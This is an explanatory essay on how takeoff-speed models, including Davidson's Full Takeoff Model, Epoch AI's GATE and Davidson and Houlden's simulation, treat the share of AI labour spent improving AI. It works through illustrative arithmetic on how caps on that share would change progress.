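# Modelling takeoff speed as a function of the share of AI labour spent on improving AI

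## The feedback loop, the share and the basic equation

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human experts to systems that far surpass them, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Guesses about it differ widely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reviews several earlier views. Nick Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible, while Erdil and Barnett doubted that a self-driven burst of software progress would continue beyond a single tenfold improvement.

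Much of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems can do research that improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument left out that AI systems also work for customers, for example by writing software for banks and answering students' questions. Whoever controls the chips has to decide what fraction of AI labour goes into making better AI. This fraction is called the research share, or s. All quantitative models of takeoff contain it, though it is often hidden inside a constant.

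### How the loop runs

Developers can improve AI either by using more computing power or by finding better software (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including a model's structure, training algorithm, data, fine-tuning and scaffolding. Scaffolding means the ordinary programs around a model that let it browse the web or split a job among several copies.

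A better training method can go into use almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software partly for this reason. Researchers therefore hold computing power fixed in many models of the loop to study how far software alone could go. If progress would keep accelerating even then, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

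As an example of the feedback loop, suppose a developer's chips can run AI systems that do the work of 1,000 human researchers, and the developer puts a tenth of that work into improving AI. That gives it 100 researcher-equivalents, where one researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labour that does the work of one human researcher. These 100 find ways to make each chip do twice as much. The same chips now do the work of 2,000 researchers, and a tenth of that is 200. The developer has doubled its research workforce without buying more chips or changing the share.

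The 200 will not necessarily find the next doubling sooner than the 100 found the last one, because the easy discoveries go first and researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's efforts. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more research labour. The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. The equation further down makes this comparison exact.

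The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a margin of error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate makes the large assumption that AI systems can do research at expert level and cost no more to run than today's. Current systems still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can complete.

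A "doubling of software" also needs a definition. Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, where a new system does the same things with less computing power, from capability improvements, where it does new things or does old things better. Only efficiency improvements convert directly into a number of workers. Davidson and Houlden measure both kinds by how many extra parallel copies would have been equally useful, so an improvement as useful as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling of software.

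Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to that conversion because a single scale implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It seems right to me that quantity can't replace genius in this way, but modellers have needed a single scale to get an equation short enough to solve.

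### Where a developer's computing power goes

A frontier AI developer uses computing power to train the models it will release, to run experiments (mostly smaller or trial training runs that test an idea), to run finished models that do research, and to run finished models for customers. Running a trained model is called inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training, experiments and research inference as separate inputs.

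Suppose an AI agent has an idea for a better training algorithm, writes the code, starts a six-hour test run and reads the results. The computing power that runs the agent is inference compute, the work the agent does is AI labour, and the computing power used for the test run is experiment compute. A developer can have plenty of AI labour but too little experiment compute, for example when a million agents are waiting for the same few test machines.

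Some cases are hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs a model many times on a task so that it can learn from the attempts that succeed. It makes sense to count this as training, because the attempts are practice and no one uses them as research. Not all internal use is research. OpenAI reports that both its technical and non-technical teams use AI assistance, and drafting a contract for the legal department doesn't help improve the next model.

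Outsiders know little about the actual split. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You (2025) that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the other 90%. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The research share is the fraction of all AI labour that goes into improving AI. If a company's models do 50 million hours of work in a month and 5 million of those hours are AI research, the research share is 10%.

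The automation share is the fraction of AI research work that AI does. Companies publish such figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, and that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The two figures differ because Anthropic counted code for the first and whole pieces of research work for the second. Neither figure measures how much of Claude's total labour goes into research, because neither denominator includes Claude's work for customers.

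Either share can be high while the other is low. Take a developer with 2,000 human researchers whose AI systems could supply the 20 million researcher-equivalents of the estimate above. If it puts one thousandth of that labour into research, it has 20,000 AI researchers next to 2,000 people. AI then does about 91% of the research, with a research share of 0.1%. Now take a developer with the same staff and much weaker systems, worth 100 researcher-equivalents in total, and let it reserve 90% of them for research. That adds 90 researchers to 2,000, so the automation share is about 4%. (Both cases are arithmetic on assumed numbers, and they treat human and AI work as interchangeable.)

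So if AI did most AI research, the research share could still be almost any size. It could even be capped at a very low level if the total supply of AI labour were large enough.

The research share is also ambiguous because it can have different denominators. A firm with 100 units of computing power might use 45 for experiments, 5 for final training, 10 for research agents and 40 for customers. The research agents then use a sixth of the firm's research compute (10 of 60) and a fifth of its inference compute (10 of 50). If the firm owns a quarter of the world's inference compute and no other firm does AI research, research agents use 5% of inference compute worldwide. If the firm then buys chips and doubles its service to customers without changing its research, the agents' share of its research compute stays at a sixth, but their share of its inference compute drops from 20% to 11%.

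OpenAI wrote in July 2026, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. Nobody can convert that figure into a fraction of OpenAI's AI labour without a starting level and the size of the customer business.

Research's share of computing power is also only an approximation of its share of AI labour. If a firm's researchers use an unreleased model that does more work per chip than the one it sells, research gets a larger share of the labour than of the chips. The basic model leaves out this difference because it applies one software level to everything.

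### From Jones's growth model to the basic equation

Most of the models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Jones wanted to know how the stock of ideas grows when people look for new ones. Applied to AI, with A for the software level and L for research labour, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The constant δ sets the units and the general productivity of research. The argument depends mainly on the other two parameters.

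Lambda (λ) is the duplication parameter. When research labour rises by 1%, the pace of discovery rises by λ%. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6, because some researchers duplicate work or wait for each other.

Beta (β) is the difficulty parameter. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate, g:

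g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, a 1% rise in the software level lowers the growth rate by about β%. If β is above zero, a constant workforce produces slower and slower proportional growth. Ord explains that in Jones's account, technology can still grow exponentially because the population keeps growing, and the number of researchers grows with it.

AI changes where the researchers come from. Let K be all the computing power that runs trained AI systems. Choose the units of A so that K × A is total AI labour in researcher-equivalents. A fraction s of it goes into improving AI. Under full automation there is no other research labour, so:

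L = s × K × A

Ord makes the same substitution, with the letter C for the computing power devoted to self-improvement, which is the product sK. Putting this into the growth rate gives the basic equation:

g = δ × (sK)^λ × A^(λ − β)

The software level A now affects the growth rate in two ways. A higher A means more AI researchers, which adds λ to the exponent on A, and harder problems, which subtracts β. The research share multiplies K, so it scales the growth rate at every level of A without changing the exponent.

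Only the product sK appears in this equation, so s can be a share of one firm's inference compute or of the world's, as long as K measures the same total. If a firm has a quarter of the world's inference compute, for example, a fifth of the firm's compute is the same amount as a twentieth of the world's.

The step from "A doubles" to "AI labour doubles" is safest when A measures how efficiently a given system runs. It is then nearly a tautology, because halving the compute needed per copy doubles the number of copies that can run. Chan and colleagues also consider the case where A measures how efficiently developers can train a system of given ability. In that case, doubling A produces a more capable system but no additional copies, so they have to assume that the system's research value rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Tadepalli lets the strength of the link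 vary by having AI labour per chip rise as A to the power η. The λ in the exponent then becomes λη, and the basic equation is the case η = 1.

### Three regimes

Everything about acceleration depends on whether λ is larger than β. The usual way to express this is the ratio of the two, the returns to research:

r = λ / β

Doubling A doubles the research labour, but it also makes the problems harder, so keeping the growth rate steady takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour as before. If r is above 1, that is less than double, so the growth rate rises. If r is below 1, it is more than double, so the growth rate falls, though software keeps improving. The dividing line is r = 1, where the extra labour is exactly enough and growth is exponential.

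The table gives an example of each regime. The parameter values are illustrative assumptions, and the last column is calculated by assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | λ | β | Labour needed to keep pace after one doubling | Next doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.78 times | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2 times | same length | 5 years |
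| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.38 times | 11% longer | 8.3 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so the last column gives takeoff speed as the time between two levels. It also shows that crossing r = 1 is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests, because the first few doublings take about as long when r is slightly below 1 as when it is slightly above.

The value of r alone does not determine the speed either. Halving both parameters in the top row, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, leaves r at 1.2 but changes the time for ten doublings to 4.3 years. Whether progress accelerates or decelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how strongly it does so depends on the difference between them.

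When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about seven and a half years in the top row. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity, and takes such a result as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. Modellers handle this in different ways; Davidson and Houlden, for example, set a ceiling on software and lower r by a constant amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. An r above 1 is best read as a claim about a limited stretch of progress.

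Researchers can also estimate the ratio r from historical data, because when research labour and software both grow at constant rates, software grows r times as fast as labour. They disagree considerably about its value.

### Adding the human researchers

Full automation is a convenient assumption and, as of autumn 2026, a false one. The simplest repair is to add the human researchers, H, to the AI ones:

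L = H + sKA

g = δ × (H + sKA)^λ × A^(−β)

When AI labour is small next to H, this is Jones's model with a fixed workforce, and growth slows as A rises. When AI labour dwarfs H, it is the basic equation. The crossover between them has a neat form. Write a for the automation share, here sKA / (H + sKA). Raising A by 1% raises total research labour by only a%, since the human part does not respond. The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ × a is greater than β, which is the same as:

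a > 1 / r

This result is derived from the mixed form and links the two shares, which were separate until now. With r = 1.2, software progress starts to accelerate on its own only when AI supplies 83% of research labour. With r = 2 the threshold is 50%, and with r at or below 1 no automation share is enough. Developers have kept adding staff and chips, so steady or rising growth today is not evidence that they have passed the threshold.

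The mixed form's weak point is that adding H and sKA treats human and AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli derives when this is valid, using a model in which research consists of many tasks. AI can do a fraction α of the tasks, and only humans can do the rest. Adding the two is correct as long as α is at least AI's share of total labour, because people can then move to the tasks AI cannot do and no type of task runs short of workers.

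Below that point, the tasks that only humans can do limit total output. The two kinds of labour combine through a formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli's baseline is σ = 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks and there are nine AI researcher-equivalents for every human, the formula makes the combined labour worth about 4.2 times the human staff, compared with ten times by simple addition. No amount of additional AI labour at the same α could raise it above 5.9 times.

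The α of this model, the share of tasks that AI could do, is therefore distinct from both the research share and the automation share. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that humans may still do a task that AI can do at equal cost, because of regulation or slow adoption.

Neither version of the equation includes experiment compute, E. Both model research as if thinking were its only scarce input, and this omission matters a good deal once there are many AI researchers.

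### The same letters with other meanings

The notation in the papers can be confusing, especially the symbol r. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, as does everything below. A case falls on the same side of 1 under both definitions, but the values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for instance, r is 3 by the definition used here and 1.4 by Ord's.

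Davidson and Houlden include experiment compute, give cognitive labour a weight α in research, and define r in a third way, as λα/β. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so their r is 1.2, while λ/β is 2.4. Because α already accounts for scarce experiments, applying a separate discount for them to the 1.2 would count that scarcity twice.

| Work | Software level (A) | Research inference compute (sK) | Human researchers (H) | Experiment compute (E) | Its measure of returns |
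|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | A | C | none | none | r = 1 + λ − β |
| Chan and colleagues | A | inside the constant k | none | none | r = λ/β |
| Davidson and Houlden | S | inside the constant d | none | C | r = λα/β |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A | K | L | E | "return to R&D", equal to λ/β |
| Tadepalli | A | Z | L | none | efficiency returns, λη/β |

A few notation collisions do not fit in the table. In Chan and colleagues' equation, E is research labour, not experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' K covers only research, so it corresponds to sK, not K, and their C is the capability of AI systems. Tadepalli uses s for the part of the growth in AI's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete) that comes from software, rather than for a research share.

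## How compute-centric models of the whole economy allocate AI labour

The basic equation takes the research share, s, and inference compute, K, as given. In practice people decide both, and AI labour that serves customers earns the money to buy more chips. Models of the whole economy therefore also track AI labour used outside research.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) specifies in advance how the share of AI labour spent on improving AI changes over time in its Full Takeoff Model. In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research institute Epoch AI, an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on research, and the share follows from that choice.

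### What the Full Takeoff Model calculates

Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from having a large economic impact to being able to replace all human cognitive work. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, and "readily" means that an organisation could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if it made this a priority. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, though he calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a web version of the simulation with adjustable parameters.

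Takeoff in this sense ends roughly where the move from human-level to far superhuman AI begins, so Davidson's durations are not comparable with estimates for that later stage, which he guessed would take less than a year.

The central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the software level. For the largest training run in the world it is:

effective compute = software level × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

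Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP, and that 10^32 would be enough for 20% of the tasks. Takeoff lasts as long as it takes to go from the lower requirement to the higher one, a 10,000-fold increase.

In this model, automating a task requires both a large enough training run and enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task now. Davidson found that a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely delayed automation.

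According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's mathematical summary, the core of the simulation is three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains the software function with a simplified version:

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

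Here, I is the research input per year, L is the number of human software researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI software researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated.

In the symbols of the basic equation, C = sKA, where s is the research share, here counting only software research. Under full automation the formula reduces to I = sKA, as before. Until then the share has an exponent of f, so changing it has less effect on research input. Halving the share lowers research input by 16% when AI has automated a quarter of research tasks, by 29% when it has automated half, and by 50% when it has automated all of them (calculated from the simplified formula). A constant cap on the share would therefore have a modest effect early in Davidson's takeoff and its full effect only at the end.

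The simulation assumes stronger bottlenecks than the simplified formula does. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, close to the 0.61 in Tadepalli's model. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise output to only eight times what people would produce alone. Near that ceiling, a smaller research share reduces output even less than the formula implies.

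### How Davidson divides the labour

In the Full Takeoff Model, capital, labour and compute shift between the three sectors along paths that Davidson chose, and no agent in the model weighs one use of AI against another. The goods and services sector gets whatever the two research sectors do not use.

The paths change at a moment he calls "wake up", when investors and other important actors notice what AI could be worth. He has this happen when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Afterwards, growth in the human labour used in software research rises from 20% to 25% a year, and growth in the labour and capital used in hardware research rises from 4% to 17%. The fraction of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. The fraction of compute used to run AI researchers also rises quickly to a limit.

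For software research, Davidson puts that ceiling at about 20% of global compute in the summary and about 10% in the full report. Because the two differ, the simulation's settings are a better source for the value when rerunning the model. He set the ceiling this high because he expected strong demand for software research after wake-up, so a notable fraction of AI systems would do it if they were useful. This is a judgement about incentives, and he had no data on actual allocations.

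The ceiling is close to the research share, but they differ in two ways. First, AI systems that design better chips also improve AI and have a separate allocation, so s is the sum of the software and hardware parts. Second, the ceiling is a share of global compute, which includes training. If training took 10% of the world's computing power and the rest ran finished models, a ceiling of 20% of all compute would be about 22% of inference compute (20/90).

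The text is less clear about how the model treats experiments, so the settings are again a better guide. In the summary, Davidson has physical compute perform a fixed part of software research, as laboratory equipment does in other fields. But in a footnote to the full report, he writes that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from experiments.

Several parameters affect how much AI labour goes into research, but only some of them would make a clean cap.

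| Setting | Davidson's value | What lowering or delaying it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on compute for AI software researchers | about 20% or about 10% of global compute | Caps the software part of the share directly |
| Compute for AI hardware researchers | separate path, rising after wake-up | Caps the hardware part of the share |
| Speed of the climb after wake-up | very rapid | Postpones the ceiling without changing it |
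| Wake-up point | 6% of tasks | Postpones the climb, but also human hiring and larger training runs |
| Growth of human software research | 25% a year after wake-up | Slows research without touching the share |

To model a 1% cap on all AI work that improves AI, a user would lower the software and hardware allocations until they added up to 1%. Lowering only the software ceiling would still allow AI to work on chips. The labour released by a cap would go into goods and services, which would raise world output and therefore spending on chips, so the cap would also indirectly speed up AI progress.

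What a given percentage leaves over depends on how much AI labour there is. Davidson works through a case in which a developer trains a fully capable AI with 10^32 FLOP in four months and then uses 10% of the same computing power to run it as a software researcher. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second to match a person, that makes about 100 million AI researchers. He guesses that by then doubling the software level would take 4 million researcher-years. By simple division the 100 million would need about two weeks, which he gives as roughly a month. With 1% of the computing power there would be 10 million researchers and the doubling would take five months. With 0.1% it would take four years. (The last two figures are arithmetic on his numbers. They keep the workforce constant during the doubling and ignore any limits from experiments or from duplicated work.)

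### The 2023 results

With human investment alone, Davidson's simple calculation gave a takeoff of 8 years, and his full simulation gave about 12. Letting AI contribute to research and production shortened the simulated takeoff to about 5 years. He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043.

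If takeoff is timed by the share of AI research tasks that AI could do, rather than the share of tasks in the whole economy, the median is 4.3 years. This is longer because the timing starts earlier. In many of the runs, AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI has already taken over much of it by the time it could do 20% of tasks elsewhere.

These numbers are approximate. A development copy of Epoch AI's model description reports medians of 3.6 years and 2045 for nominally the same model. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Davidson put the median at 3 years, the 10th percentile at 0.3 years and the 90th at 20 years.

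He also tested which parameters mattered most by switching each between a cautious and an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the gap in training compute between 20% and 100% automation. The next most important were the penalty for doing research in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much unautomated tasks slow research, and the extent to which longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run.

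The research share is not on that list, which is unsurprising because Davidson set its ceiling at 20%. From there the share could rise at most fivefold, whereas effective compute grows by a factor of thousands during takeoff. A cap could change the share by much more than fivefold, since lowering it to 0.02% would be a thousandfold cut. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about how much a severe cap would matter.

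In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer pointed out that varying one parameter at a time can mislead when its effect depends on the others, and asked for averages over the other parameters' values and for tests of pairs. For example, the share of AI labour spent on improving AI could be irrelevant or decisive depending on how much computing power it takes to train the first human-level AI. In Davidson's best-guess case, the world could run about 10 trillion such systems by the time it had trained the first one, so even 0.1% of them would be 10 billion researchers. If training took less than 10^28 FLOP, he thought there might not be enough computing power to run the AI researchers needed for a significant speed-up, even without a cap.

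The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. They start from a world in which AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks and firms spent, by Davidson's guess, $10 billion to $20 billion a year on AI software research. Many people already thought his training requirement was too high. When he reran the model with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date moved to 2033. Later modellers mostly changed the model's structure as well as its inputs. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model left out the rest of the economy and held computing power fixed, while Cunningham and colleagues separated experiments from the inference that runs AI researchers.

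### Objections to the way the model allocates labour

Human workers in the Full Takeoff Model change jobs instantly. They spread their time evenly over the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so if five equally important tasks remain, each gets 20%. When AI takes over one of the five, the workers immediately give 25% to each of the other four. Davidson lists this as a limitation because retraining takes time, so the model has too many people improving AI. He replies that the delay matters most when AI takes over whole jobs, and less when it does part of a job and the worker carries on with the rest. The second case seems a fair description of programming with AI assistance, though it will apply less as AI systems take on complete research projects.

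The model also assumes that AI labour starts work without delay. The reviewer objected that runaway growth depends on this assumption. If every new version of the software takes at least a month to put to use, the loop cannot run faster than once a month, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson expected delays to be short in AI research and chip production, because they have no customers to win over and face fewer regulations. If he was wrong, the share of AI labour working on research would stay below the ceiling for some time, so a cap just below the ceiling would change little.

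Another objection is that the version of the model the reviewer saw had the tradeoff between training and thinking time switched off, which the reviewer rated a serious flaw. An AI system can often do better on a problem if it works for longer or makes many attempts, so a developer can make up for a smaller training run with more inference. Davidson gives the example of a training run a hundred times too small for full automation. A developer with enough computing power to run 100 billion fully capable systems might use it for longer thinking instead and get the output of 1 billion of them. Davidson reports that including this tradeoff brings the best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

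More inference compute can make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If a cap leaves them too little compute for long thinking, it therefore delays the automation of research tasks, and f falls along with C. A model in which inference compute only adds more researchers would miss this delay and underestimate the cap's effect.

Davidson's model starts with 1.6 million people in AI software research in 2022, which he says is 10 to 100 times too many. He considered the error harmless because training compute nearly always determined when AI automated a task. But the model counts a task as automated only once AI can replace everyone who does it, so an inflated workforce makes this requirement too strict. The error might matter only under a tight cap on AI labour for research, where this requirement could start to affect when tasks are automated.

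Davidson acknowledged the largest gap in his model, which is that it leaves out incentives to invest. He relied instead on what he called "hacky assumptions" about how spending would change after wake-up, including the 20% ceiling.

### GATE and its planner

Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) to calculate investment rather than take it as an input. One module converts spending on AI into effective compute. A second calculates which tasks that compute can automate and how many digital workers it can supply. A third combines AI labour, human labour and capital to produce output, part of which funds the next round of AI investment.

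In GATE, a planner who can foresee the future divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner's aim is to maximise total consumption over time, with future consumption discounted. The planner also divides effective compute between training, which extends the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which adds more AI labour to the tasks it can already do. Building up computing hardware or ordinary capital too fast incurs high adjustment costs.

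The model treats displaced workers more flexibly than Davidson's does. A user can assume they either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force permanently, but can't choose anything in between.

In GATE, AI labour helps to produce output, and output pays for research, so none of the model's choices directly sets the fraction of AI labour that does research. The nearest equivalent to s is the fraction of output spent on hardware and software research. If a single kind of output pays for everything, spending 2% of it on research is equivalent to using 2% of the economy's AI labour, human labour and capital for research. Real AI research probably uses much more AI labour per dollar than hotels or farming do, so the fraction of output would understate s.

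The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the paper for Epoch AI. In *Comments from Ryan*, he judged that GATE captured the flow of money from automation into new chip factories better than earlier models, including Davidson's.

### Why GATE's returns figure needs converting

GATE's users can also change the returns to research investment. One possible setting has software returns of 0.14 and initial spending of $10 billion a year. That spending is at the lower end of Davidson's guess for the early 2020s. It could be badly wrong to read the 0.14 as a prediction that software progress would quickly slow down, even though it is below the dividing line of r = 1.

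"Returns" can refer to several quantities. Davidson's figure is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and his best guess was 1.25. In the notation used here, that is 1/β, which equals r only if duplicated work is negligible (λ = 1). Another modeller might use "returns" for λ alone. If 0.14 were a λ, then r would be 0.14/β, which is 1.4 if β is 0.1 and 0.7 if β is 0.2. The same 0.14 could therefore lead to acceleration or slowdown, depending on β.

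A second adjustment is necessary because the research input is money and not AI labour. In an economy where research receives a fixed fraction of output, doubling the software level no longer doubles research automatically. It raises research only as much as it raises output, and that may be far less if buildings, machines or human workers are scarce. Suppose a 1% rise in the software level raises output by ε%. Software growth then speeds up only if λ × ε is greater than β, which is the same as:

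r > 1 / ε

Davidson's simplified formula for goods and services gives ε = 0.5 under full automation, because capital accounts for the other half. Even a correctly converted r would then have to be compared with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, until the economy had accumulated more capital. The threshold of 2 is derived from the basic equation, using Davidson's value as an illustration, but GATE has its own production function.

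### A fixed share and a chosen share under a cap

A cap on the research share works differently when the model optimises that share, as a two-period example shows. Suppose a planner divides one unit of AI labour between making goods and improving AI in the first period, and all AI labour makes goods in the second. Putting the whole unit into research would raise the second period's labour by 50%, and returns to research diminish, with λ = 0.5. The best research share depends on how much weight the second period gets, for instance because it lasts longer.

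| Weight of the second period | Planner's share | Improvement in AI | Share under a 10% cap | Improvement under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Twice the first | 25% | 25% | 10% | 15.8% |

These figures are arithmetic on assumed numbers, not output from GATE. The cap has no effect in the first row because the planner would have stayed below it anyway. But in the Full Takeoff Model, a 10% cap on a 20% path always halves the share, whether or not research at that level was worthwhile. A modeller who uses GATE must add the cap as an extra constraint on the planner and check which years it affects.

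In the second row, the cap reduces the improvement in AI by more than a third, but the weighted total of goods falls by only about 1%. The last units of research are worth barely more than the goods they displace, so the planner loses little by giving them up. With many rounds of feedback, the losses would compound and could become much larger. Still, a cap's effects on takeoff speed and on prosperity can differ greatly in size, and a model with a fixed path and no planner does not measure the effect on prosperity.

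If a cap covers only software research, the planner can also respond by spending the money on hardware research or more chips, and with perfect foresight can do so before the cap takes effect. Settings other than the cap also change the share. Higher returns to research speed up progress in Davidson's model only because each researcher achieves more. In GATE, they also give the planner a reason to spend more on research, so comparing two runs with different returns mixes both effects unless the modeller holds the share constant.

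GATE can optionally model a planner who ignores part of the benefit that research brings to society and therefore invests too little in it. In the example, a planner who counted only half of the benefit in the second row would choose 6.25% instead of 25%. This option works more like a tax on research than a cap, because the share would still rise whenever research became more valuable.

GATE's planner values only consumption, and the model assigns no danger to a fast takeoff itself, so a cap that changes the planner's choice can only make the result worse. A modeller who thinks speed is risky would have to add that risk to the model.

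Epoch AI used a planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, so the planner's share is not a forecast of what those companies will do. They might spend less on research than the planner would, because rivals copy their discoveries, or more, because each wants to stay ahead.

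## How models of software progress alone represent the share

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both track spending across the whole economy. Other modellers study only how fast and how far better software could carry progress on existing chips once AI can do most or all of AI research. Their equations include no customers or chip purchases, so nothing competes with research for AI labour, and the modeller need not state the research share explicitly. The share is still implicit in the equations, and where it enters them determines whether a smaller share would only slow progress or could also keep it from accelerating.

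### A share hidden in the starting speed

Eth and Davidson start from ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), a system that can do every task in AI research and development. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. A "large portion" of this labour, which they don't quantify, could then go into software research. They also warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. The size of the portion would then matter a great deal, because 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, and a tenth of them would do the work of a few hundred.

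In the toy model used to explain the loop, all AI labour goes into improving AI. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing.

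Suppose AI researchers spend only a quarter of their time on papers and the rest on customers. Every doubling then takes four times as long. By arithmetic on the toy model, successive doublings in the accelerating case take 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and the model reaches infinity after 32 months. In the fizzling case, they take 8, 12 and 18 months. The smaller share delays every doubling but doesn't change whether progress accelerates or fizzles.

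Davidson and Houlden turn the same idea into a simulation. Their equation for research labour is:

L = d × S

Here S is the software level, and the constant d covers everything else that determines the amount of research labour. In the notation of the basic equation, d is sK, the research share times inference compute. Davidson and Houlden choose how fast software improves at the start of the simulation, which fixes d together with the other constants, so they never choose a value for d itself. The starting speed therefore already accounts for a constant research share.

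It is possible to work backwards to the share they had in mind. They stipulate that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Take the developer imagined earlier, with 2,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million. It would need 1.8 million researcher-equivalents for research, a share of 9%. If its chips could run only 2 million, the same stipulation would imply a share of 90%. (Both figures are arithmetic on assumed numbers.)

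How much faster would software improve with 900 times the labour but no more computing power for experiments? Davidson and Houlden collected several answers:

- A survey asked five AI researchers directly, and the typical answer implied about 10 times faster software progress.
- When the same survey asked about each source of the speed-up separately, the answers implied 28 times.
- Interviews for AI 2027, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. This led to an estimate of 21 times.
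- Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives 15 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5.

They settled on a range of 2 to 32 times with a median of 8, which is below most of these answers. They were cautious partly because weaker AI systems will have made many of the easy discoveries before ASARA arrives.

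Their equation also shows how strongly the share affects the starting speed. With a tenth of the share, a developer could run 3 AI systems per human researcher instead of 30. The pace would then be 7.6 times the old one instead of 15 times, so a tenfold cut in research labour would halve the speed-up. (This is arithmetic on their formula, with each copy thinking as fast as before and experiment compute unchanged.)

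### What Davidson and Houlden's simulation shows

The simulation needs three more inputs besides the starting speed.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r, after allowing for scarce experiments | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Rise in the pace of progress from 1% more parallel labour | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
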